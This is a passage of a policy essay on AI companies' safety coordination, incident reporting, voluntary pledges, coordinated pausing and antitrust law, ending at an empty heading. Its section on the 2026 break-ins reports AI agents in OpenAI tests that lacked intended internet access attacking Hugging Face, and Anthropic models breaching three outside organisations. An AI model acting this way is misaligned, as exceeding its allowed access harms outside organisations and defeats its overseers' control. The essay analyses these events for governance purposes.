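In April 2026 reports emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum for a more commercial purpose, exchanging information to detect Chinese companies copying their models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The copying is done by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but these firms object to rivals doing it in breach of their terms of service. One person familiar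 with US officials' findings said such copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

The copying case is consistent with firms sharing more readily when their revenue is at stake, but it does not establish that they do. The members had signed an agreement covering biological threats a year earlier, and nobody outside the Forum knows which subject produces more warnings. Copying is also a safety concern, because distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, as the Forum's director told the US Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). Even with revenue at stake, the firms limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed, according to the Hindustan Times.

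Embarrassment may affect what companies share more than revenue does. When a company reports a copying attempt, it and the rivals it warns are the victims, but reporting its own dangerous mistake gives competitors, regulators and possible litigants something to use against it. If this is right, voluntary sharing will work best against outside attackers and worst for incidents that a developer caused.

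Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, especially for distillation, and for clearer guidance on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. He also advised against building new channels where existing ones would do. He heads an existing channel, so he has an interest in that advice, but trust probably does take longer to build than a means of communication.

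By September 2026, the three companies were also cooperating more directly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited airlines as a precedent and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data.

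The companies disagree less than it seems if they have different activities in mind. Existing law probably allows companies to exchange attack warnings, as Lehane suggested, while Anthropic's chief executive had just called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was wary of exemptions because the largest firms could use them to raise barriers against smaller ones, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quoted Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

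The cartel worry is strongest for the planned standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarised later reports that the body would set standards for incident reports, pre-release tests and the certification of outside auditors. If it also decided who counted as a safe developer, it could shut competitors out. By contrast, large companies lose little by passing warnings to a smaller one, and doing so helps protect everybody, so an exemption could require them to share with any developer that meets the same security rules.

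### The formal comparison: disease outbreaks

States already have a binding system for warning one another about disease, the International Health Regulations. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the regulations in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, and they apply to nearly every country. Each state must have a focal point that WHO can reach at any hour. National authorities must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours of receiving them. If an event qualifies, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

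Under the regulations, even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new type of human influenza qualifies automatically. Officials decide whether other events qualify by answering four questions.

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

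They must notify WHO if the answer to any two is yes. This duty applies whatever the cause, including laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Officials can send what they know and add to it later. This addresses one of the Frontier Model Forum's objections to short deadlines, that early reports force companies to guess at causes.

WHO can ask a state to verify news reports or other unofficial signs before the state has reported anything itself, and the state then has 24 hours to give an initial reply. But WHO cannot fine a state, and it needs the state's consent to send inspectors. If a government refuses to cooperate, WHO can at most tell other countries what it knows.

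COVID-19 tested these arrangements. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authorities about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. Chinese researchers had the virus's genetic sequence by 5 January, but none published it until 11 January. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General declared an international emergency on 30 January.

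The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events at the request of WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. It was at least as critical of the many governments that had the warning but spent February waiting to see what would happen. Faster notification would have given them more time, but there is little reason to think they would all have used it.

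States also have a reason not to report outbreaks, because doing so can lead to travel bans. South Africa announced the Omicron variant on 25 November 2021, and within about two days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The regulations ask governments to justify such measures to WHO but do not compensate the country that reported the outbreak. Amendments that took effect in 2025 added a higher level of alert and a committee to help with implementation, but the regulations still contain no penalties, and neither does the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025.

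Mengesha acknowledges that countries' capacity lags behind their formal duties but still considers the regulations a useful model, because a fixed deadline creates common knowledge while the facts are uncertain. That seems right, since everyone could compare China's replies with the deadline and see that they were slow. AI has no global equivalent, although the United States announced an incident channel with China in September 2026.

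### Who knew what in the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that developers use to store and share models and code. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. The press reported that two OpenAI models were involved, but many copies of a model can run at once. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

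| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three outside organisations in tests dating back to April |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |

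The dates in the first three rows come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). They show that the chain failed at its first step, before any question of secrecy arose. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI, which had records that could identify the attacker, apparently did not connect them with an attack until a week after it ended. Hugging Face warned the public four days before OpenAI understood its own part in the attack.

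A private channel among the large developers would have helped only if Hugging Face's evidence had reached them and each had then searched its own records. Hugging Face is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so the Forum's agreement gave it no automatic way to share that evidence with them. Public disclosure served as the warning instead. It may also have helped Anthropic find its own cases, since The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* describes Anthropic discovering them after the Hugging Face attack.

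Anthropic's record is mixed. It disclosed cases that might have stayed hidden, but the earliest was already about three months old. The three organisations remained unnamed, and outsiders can't judge how promptly each received the details it needed to check its systems.

Australia also received delayed notice, in its case about the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Delay does the most harm when the affected party has noticed nothing, because it cannot start investigating until the notice arrives. A government agency also has more people to tell than a company, from the security service to the citizens whose records it holds.

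Existing law does little for victims of this kind. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report certain critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly and doesn't require developers to tell an organisation that a model has broken into its systems. Few governments have anything comparable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

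Companies' responses have mostly concerned prevention. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for stronger cyber defences, shared intelligence and better testing. On 3 December the signatories of a White House accord set dates for internal controls on what their models may access, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. A simple disclosure rule would complement these efforts by requiring a developer whose model enters someone else's system to tell the owner within a day of finding out, even if the developer doesn't yet know why it happened. The owner could then protect itself while the developer investigated.

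### Rehearsing the response

In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers work through an invented crisis together. The organisers reveal the story in stages, and after each stage participants say what they would do, whom they would call and what authority they would need. The exercise is cheap because nobody moves equipment or people. It is meant to expose gaps, such as two agencies each expecting the other to issue the warning.

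NTI, the non-profit behind the AI and biology forum, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in March 2021. Nineteen senior figures from several continents responded to a scenario in which terrorists released an engineered strain of monkeypox virus in a fictional country. By the end of the scenario, the virus had infected more than three billion people and killed about 270 million. Participants found that governments lacked agreed signals for early action. They recommended that WHO issue graded alerts and that countries decide in advance which measures each level would trigger. They also called for a new international body to reduce biological risks from technology, and NTI helped to launch one in 2024.

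Countries that acted early did much better in the scenario, but the organisers wrote that outcome, so it is not evidence that early action works. The exercise gave better evidence about the participants, who had to admit that they did not know who would do what. NTI had set the fictional attack in May 2022. A real mpox outbreak happened to draw worldwide attention that month, and people online cited the exercise as proof of a plot.

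The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. After a second exercise that September, the agency published a playbook in January 2025 that explains what information companies can volunteer, to whom, and what the government will do with it. This is a more concrete result than most expert workshops produce. But the playbook helps only after someone realises that there is something to share, and in July 2026 OpenAI took a week to realise this. A better drill for AI developers would begin with an outsider's report of an attack and test how quickly the company could tell whether its own systems were involved.

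### A registry of if–then plans

Exercises show what their participants would do, but Mengesha wants a lasting record covering everyone whose decisions would matter. Under his proposed Scenario Response Registry, an independent panel would write crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for those scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

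Comparing the filed plans is useful because it can show where they conflict. A developer might plan to have its cloud provider shut a model down, while the cloud provider plans to wait for a government order and the government expects the developer to act first. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but if all three parties followed their plans, no one would act. Mengesha would let only the relevant parties see the detailed filings, so that attackers could not read them.

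The main objection is that companies would have good reason to file long, impressive plans with vague triggers. As he himself points out, vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and rivals. A precise trigger would also take away managers' freedom to decide that an alarm is false.

Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power, and having companies post bonds that they lose if they fail to act as promised. These bonds may have to be very large. Suppose that acting on a trigger would cost a company $100 million and that the authority has a 25% chance of proving that the company ignored it. On financial grounds alone, keeping the promise is cheaper only if the bond exceeds $400 million. If vague wording cuts the chance of proof to 5%, the bond must exceed $2 billion. Vague wording thus weakens the penalty that is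 supposed to discourage it, which gives a company that helps write the definitions a financial reason to keep them vague.

A promise to answer another party's incident report within 12 hours, at a given telephone number, is more precise than a promise to pause if a model becomes dangerous, which leaves almost everything open to argument. It also requires so little that a company has few reasons to refuse. Mengesha argues that partial coordination is still worth having because it reduces uncertainty about what others will do. A first registry could list contact points, deadlines and who can shut down which systems. With such a registry, Hugging Face would have known whom to call, though OpenAI would not have recognised its own agents any sooner.

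## Voluntary pledges by AI companies

A voluntary pledge is a public commitment that no law requires, such as a promise to answer a rival's incident report within 12 hours. AI companies have made far more demanding pledges about testing, security, outside inspection and even stopping development.

A pledge can change behaviour without legal force. It creates a common expectation, so a manager who wants to skip a test has to explain why to staff, customers and reporters. It makes a breach visible, because anyone who learns what the company did can compare it with the pledge. It also reduces the fear of moving first, since a company expects to lose less from a three-month delay for testing if it thinks its competitors will delay too.

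Some pledges gain legal force indirectly. The FTC can sue an American company for deceiving consumers, and a broken public promise may count as deception. Investors can sue over false statements in a share prospectus, and Anthropic had drafted one by September 2026, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Both routes work best against specific false claims and are of little use against a promise to do something "where appropriate".

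### When it pays to keep a promise

Suppose a company gains 10 units of value by breaking a pledge but loses 40, in customers, staff and goodwill, if the breach is discovered. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected loss is 40*p*, so the company benefits on average from breaking the pledge unless *p* is at least 25%. The arithmetic is the same as for the bonds in Mengesha's registry, with reputation in place of the bond.

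The more a company gains from breaking its pledge, the higher the chance of discovery must be to deter it. If a competitor's new model raises the gain from a breach to 20, the company needs to face a 50% chance of discovery. Above 40, even certain discovery is not enough. A pledge that holds when competition is weak may therefore fail during a race, even if the people involved have not changed.

Discovery also requires somebody to notice the breach and be free to tell people who care about it. If an inspector has a 60% chance of noticing, but a confidentiality agreement leaves only a 40% chance that the news then gets out, the overall chance of discovery is 24%, just short of what is needed.

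A company can also avoid complying by announcing that it is changing the pledge. Suppose the bad publicity from openly withdrawing does 8 units of harm to a company, and abandoning the pledge gains it 10. The company does better to withdraw than to comply, however likely a secret violation is to be discovered. A long notice period would help, because competitors and governments could respond before the company benefited.

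### Promises that depend on rivals

An unconditional pledge binds a company whatever others do, while a conditional one binds it only as long as its rivals do the same. The difference matters most for pledges to delay or stop, as a simple game between two companies shows. The numbers in the game are what each company earns.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | Both earn 8 | Company earns 0, rival 10 |
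| **Company releases at once** | Company earns 10, rival 0 | Both earn 4 |

Without a pledge, each company earns more by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 4. If one company promises unconditionally to delay, its rival can earn 10 by releasing or 8 by delaying, so it releases. A conditional promise produces a better result in this game. If the company promises to delay only as long as its rival does, the rival can earn 8 by delaying or 4 by releasing, so it delays.

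The conditional promise works only if the company can see what its rival is doing. Let *q* be the chance that the company notices a secret violation in time to respond. The rival then expects 4*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 6*q*, from cheating, which is less than 8 only if *q* is above one third. False alarms are also harmful because they end the delay for both companies when neither has cheated.

A pledge that binds a company only if its rivals comply becomes more fragile as the number of rivals grows. If it depends on five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is about 59%. Many useful pledges don't need this condition. A company that protects its model weights or warns the victim of a break-in gives its rivals little advantage, so it has no good reason to wait for them.

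### Four pledges and their designs

Four collective texts show how little the basic design has changed since 2023.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, in three rounds | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 | 9 or 10, depending on the official copy |
| Main duties | Test models, protect weights, share risk information, publish limitations | Set risk thresholds, and stop if safeguards can't keep a model below them | Run four layers of control and audit | Disclose known risks and build shutdown mechanisms |
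| Deadlines | None | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None at signing, some added in December | None |
| Outside checks | Outside experts test models, but nobody checks compliance | Each company explains how outsiders take part | An auditor that each company hires | Independent evaluators "where appropriate", and oversight by national authorities |
| Penalties | None | None | None | None |

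The Biden administration obtained the first set of voluntary pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies agreed to test for biological and chemical risks, among others, before releasing models more powerful than those then available. They intended the pledges to last until regulation addressed the same issues.

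Governments and companies went further at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to define what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the strongest commitment in any of the four texts, but each company sets its own threshold, so it can keep the promise by raising the threshold. The Seoul group also had the widest reach, with companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

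The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, argued in a paper before the next summit that international risk thresholds could help with AI as they do in other safety-critical industries. It also reported that France's envoy, Anne Bouverot, wanted the summit to produce concrete action rather than more voluntary commitments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 covers how a company organises its controls. Donald Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers.

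- Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from entering other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and oversees the repairs.

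The layers resemble those that banks and listed companies use to check their accounts. They could catch a control that a company has documented but doesn't apply, but an auditor needs a standard to check against. Business Standard notes that the Accord provides neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings, so for now each company chooses its own auditor and largely decides what the auditor tests.

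Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

The Paris text of 9 November 2026 came from a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace. It commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. But developers only "acknowledge" the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open models, and they promise to support independent evaluation only where appropriate and consistent with existing practice.

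Official copies of the Paris declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI and all four civil society signatories. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra states but not the missing company.

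The copies also differ in substance. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification, meaning checks by others that a party keeps its promises, among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy leaves the word out of the same sentence.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both 2026 texts. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions. It also reports that the text contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it was too weak.

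### What followed the 2026 signatures

The Accord has moved faster than the Paris text. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates, which CNA reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
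| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these dates had arrived by 4 December, so the meeting produced a schedule but no evidence of compliance. An outsider could easily check whether a company has hired an auditor if the company names the auditor. Minimum standards are harder to judge because the signatories are to write them.

*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement as saying that the roadmap must cover biosecurity. But the stated purpose of the controls is to prevent models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", which responds to the summer's break-ins. Such controls would do little to stop a model from giving a user dangerous biological advice while operating only within the systems it is meant to use.

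Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its report could cover the Accord's first deadlines if the companies disclose enough information to assess.

The Paris signatories promised a public repository of evaluation results and work on rapid alert systems, but set no date for either. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Four weeks later, the clearest result was the longer list of states, and there was no public sign that the repository existed.

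### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and judged each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over 50%. A zero means that the researchers found no qualifying disclosure, and a company with that score may still have protected its weights. Some firms may have kept quiet because describing their defences would help a thief. A high score, in turn, might reflect good public communication rather than good security.

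The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether each company published the framework it promised. According to a January 2026 copy of the EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, an informal wiki page, ten of the original 16 had done so. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not, almost a year after the deadline. Some of them might argue that they had nothing to report because they built no frontier models, but they did not make that reservation when they signed.

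*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated a numerical limit on acceptable risk or the capability level at which they would pause. The researchers worked with SaferAI, a non-profit that favours stricter risk management. Their criteria go well beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so the low scores are evidence of weak policies more than of broken promises.

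Neither study checked inside a company whether staff followed the policy, which outsiders can rarely do. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise of transparency. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing such documents, so neither side could prove its case.

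That dispute was possible because the promise was to publish a document, and anyone could see when it appeared. Internal conduct usually becomes public much later, if at all. According to New York Times reporting that Basu summarises, OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. The public learned of this only in late September 2026. If the account is right, someone grading OpenAI's published policies that spring would have missed the dismissed warnings.

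### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. A version from October 2024 made the promise less absolute by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger point without equivalent ones, on the theory that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025.

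The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In the two-company game, Anthropic was refusing to accept the outcome where it earns 0 and its rival earns 10.

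Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation non-profit, liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Other critics thought the company was dropping its best-known promise just as keeping it became expensive. The policy newsletter Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Anthropic's reasoning about a lone pause is sound but incomplete, and the new condition is badly suited to the problem. When several developers are close together, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause even if all recognised the danger. The pressure to cut corners is also greatest then. A promise to pause if the others do would cover this case. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain. That promise makes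 no exception for a company that is behind.

To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly, so critics could compare the old and new versions. They could not have done so if the company had left the promise on its website and ignored it. But other companies had copied the idea of a safety framework from Anthropic, and its retreat set a precedent for them to retreat too.

### Proposals to slow down together

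*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how companies that will not stop work alone could try to stop together. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some work and tells the other developers, who pause similar work. The developers then study the danger and add precautions, and they resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists this scheme among the proposals for going beyond broad principles.

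Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to coordinate a pause. Companies could pause under public pressure alone, sign an agreement with one another, all submit to the same auditor, or be required by law to pause. A shared auditor would make false alarms and secret violations less likely because it would see every developer's test results and could apply one standard.

The idea gained support in 2026, when employees of AI companies took it up in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees cannot make commitments for their companies, but they can raise the chance that violations are discovered, since they are often the first to know when a company ignores its policy. Governments that signed the Paris text promised employees confidential channels for raising such concerns without retaliation.

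Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also expressed support, but the evaluator pledge was the only new company commitment.

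It makes sense to start with evaluators because the other steps depend on them. A conditional pause needs each company to know what the others are doing, and rivals will not open their training runs to one another. An external evaluator who works inside a company can see experiments that never appear in published reports. In the earlier example, raising the chance of public discovery from 10% to 40% would increase the expected loss from a breach from 4 to 16, which is more than the gain of 10.

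How much an outside evaluator can achieve depends on the terms of access. An evaluator whom the company selects, pays and can dismiss at will has reason to soften criticism. One who cannot publish without the company's approval may find problems but have no effect on what the company does. Under a stronger pledge, the company would appoint the evaluator for a fixed term, give access to internal models as well as released ones, and allow the evaluator to report a serious breach to a government body. The company would also have to announce any early dismissal, since that might be the only warning outsiders get.

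### Could a joint slowdown be illegal?

A company can delay a model on its own without breaking competition law, but an agreement among competitors to delay their models is much riskier, because American courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever its motive. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect public safety. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition and an industry could not overrule that choice.

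Even a public offer to coordinate can create antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to suggest terms on which his company and its only major rival could end a price war. The FTC could object whether or not the rival accepted. "We will pause if our competitors pause" has a similar form, though it is not an offer to fix prices and a court might well treat it differently. Conditional pledges, the kind most likely to work, therefore carry the most antitrust risk.

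White House involvement would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The American law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. By the time this analysis appeared in October, plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, but even if the FTC took no action, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

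Safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a genuine technical standard against its effect on competition, especially if the process is open and smaller companies can meet the standard. Developers could agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, have an independent body run the tests, and then each decide separately how to respond to the results. This carries less legal risk than agreeing on release dates, but developers lose some of the assurance about each other's actions that makes coordination worthwhile.

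European law gives companies more room to justify an agreement by its public benefit. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers with most of the European market to agree to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission accepted that the reductions in energy use and pollution outweighed the loss of choice. AI developers could make a similar argument for withholding a dangerous class of model, but nobody can measure the harm avoided by a three-month pause nearly as precisely as the washing machine makers could measure the electricity saved.

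In the United States, Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, but the Banks–Schiff bill covers the sharing of risk information and would not protect an agreement to slow down. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the president would have to find a threat to national defence or preparedness, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants to stay ahead of China.

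## Negotiating a shared text among companies, governments and civil society

Companies that coordinate their safety work on their own run antitrust risks and have little reason to write strict terms. In a negotiated code, civil society groups, governments and independent experts also shape the wording, and a law may give the finished text some weight even if signing is voluntary. Agreement is harder to reach because participants who want different things have to accept the same wording.

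### The tools of compromise

In many such negotiations, a neutral chair keeps a single draft. The chair asks each party what is wrong with it, revises it and asks again. Nobody has to accept anything until the chair presents a final version to take or leave. If each side brings its own text instead, the talks can become a contest over whose document survives. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators went through about 23 drafts in 13 days before Egypt and Israel agreed. The method gives the chair a good deal of power, because people mostly comment on what is in a draft and may not notice what is missing.

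If a paragraph stays stuck, the chair can send the people who object most to work on it in a small group. A handful of people can try out wording much faster than a meeting of hundreds. Everyone else then receives a finished compromise that is awkward to reopen, so the choice of group members matters a great deal.

Optional chapters let a party accept part of a text instead of rejecting all of it. But when everyone's safety depends on the weakest participant, the party that skips a chapter may be the one that most needs it. Phased deadlines give people time to prepare, but the risk remains in the meantime. A review clause commits the parties to reopening the text on a set date or after a set event. This makes it easier to accept losing an argument now, although a review can weaken a text as easily as strengthen it.

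### A package deal in numbers

The most useful tool is often a package deal, which combines several proposals so that each side gives up something it cares about less. For example, if civil society groups want external testing of new models and companies want a longer deadline for complying with the code, a package could include both.

| | Value to civil society | Value to companies |
|---|---|---|
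| External testing | +5 | −2 |
| Longer deadline | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

If the two proposals are decided separately under a consensus rule, companies block the testing, civil society blocks the longer deadline, and no one gains anything. Combining the proposals gives each side a gain of 3, so neither has a reason to object. If both sides cared most about the same clause, there might be nothing to trade.

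The chair has to keep testing and the deadline in a single deal. If the companies accepted testing first, civil society would already have its 5 points and would lose 2 by agreeing to the deadline. Negotiators therefore often treat every clause as provisional until they have agreed on the whole text.

A similar problem can arise after signing. The companies get their extra time at once, but the testing comes later and may never happen. If *r* is the chance that it happens, the package is worth 5*r* − 2 to civil society, which gains only if *r* is above 40%. Credible enforcement can therefore make a deal possible by raising *r* above that level.

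Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their losses. If they claim to lose 6 points from testing instead of 2, the package appears to leave them 1 point worse off. Civil society may then accept weaker tests to rescue a deal that the companies would have signed anyway. A package can also harm people outside the negotiation. If the rest of the public loses 8 points from the longer deadline, both sides still sign, although the overall result is a loss of 2 points.

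### Agreeing to different things

Vague wording can let parties sign a text without agreeing on what it requires. Suppose a draft requires "appropriate external testing" and a company plans to release ten models. Civil society groups expect outsiders to test all ten, while the company expects outside tests only for the two it considers new enough to be risky. Both sides sign, and they discover the disagreement when the company releases one of the other eight without outside tests.

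If nobody has authority to interpret the text, the company's reading prevails, because the company decides whether to call in the testers. If a regulator has that authority, the two sides have left the decision to the regulator. This may be sensible when nobody yet knows what good testing looks like, but both sides should know they are doing it. A chair can check whether they read the draft the same way by showing each side, separately, the same ten hypothetical releases and asking which ones the draft covers.

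### A voluntary code under a binding law

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the fullest attempt so far to negotiate a shared text for AI. It falls under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 53 of the Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and comply with copyright law. Article 55 adds safety and security duties for providers of the few models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm linked to the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

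The EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose AI are short and general. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late, and formal technical standards would have taken too long. They therefore provided for a code that explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, and the AI Board, which represents member states, confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

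The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or was inadequate, so companies could not escape their duties by dragging out the talks. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states keep the decisive role in international AI negotiations even when many others take part. Public authorities had a similar role here.

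### Thirteen drafters and a thousand commenters

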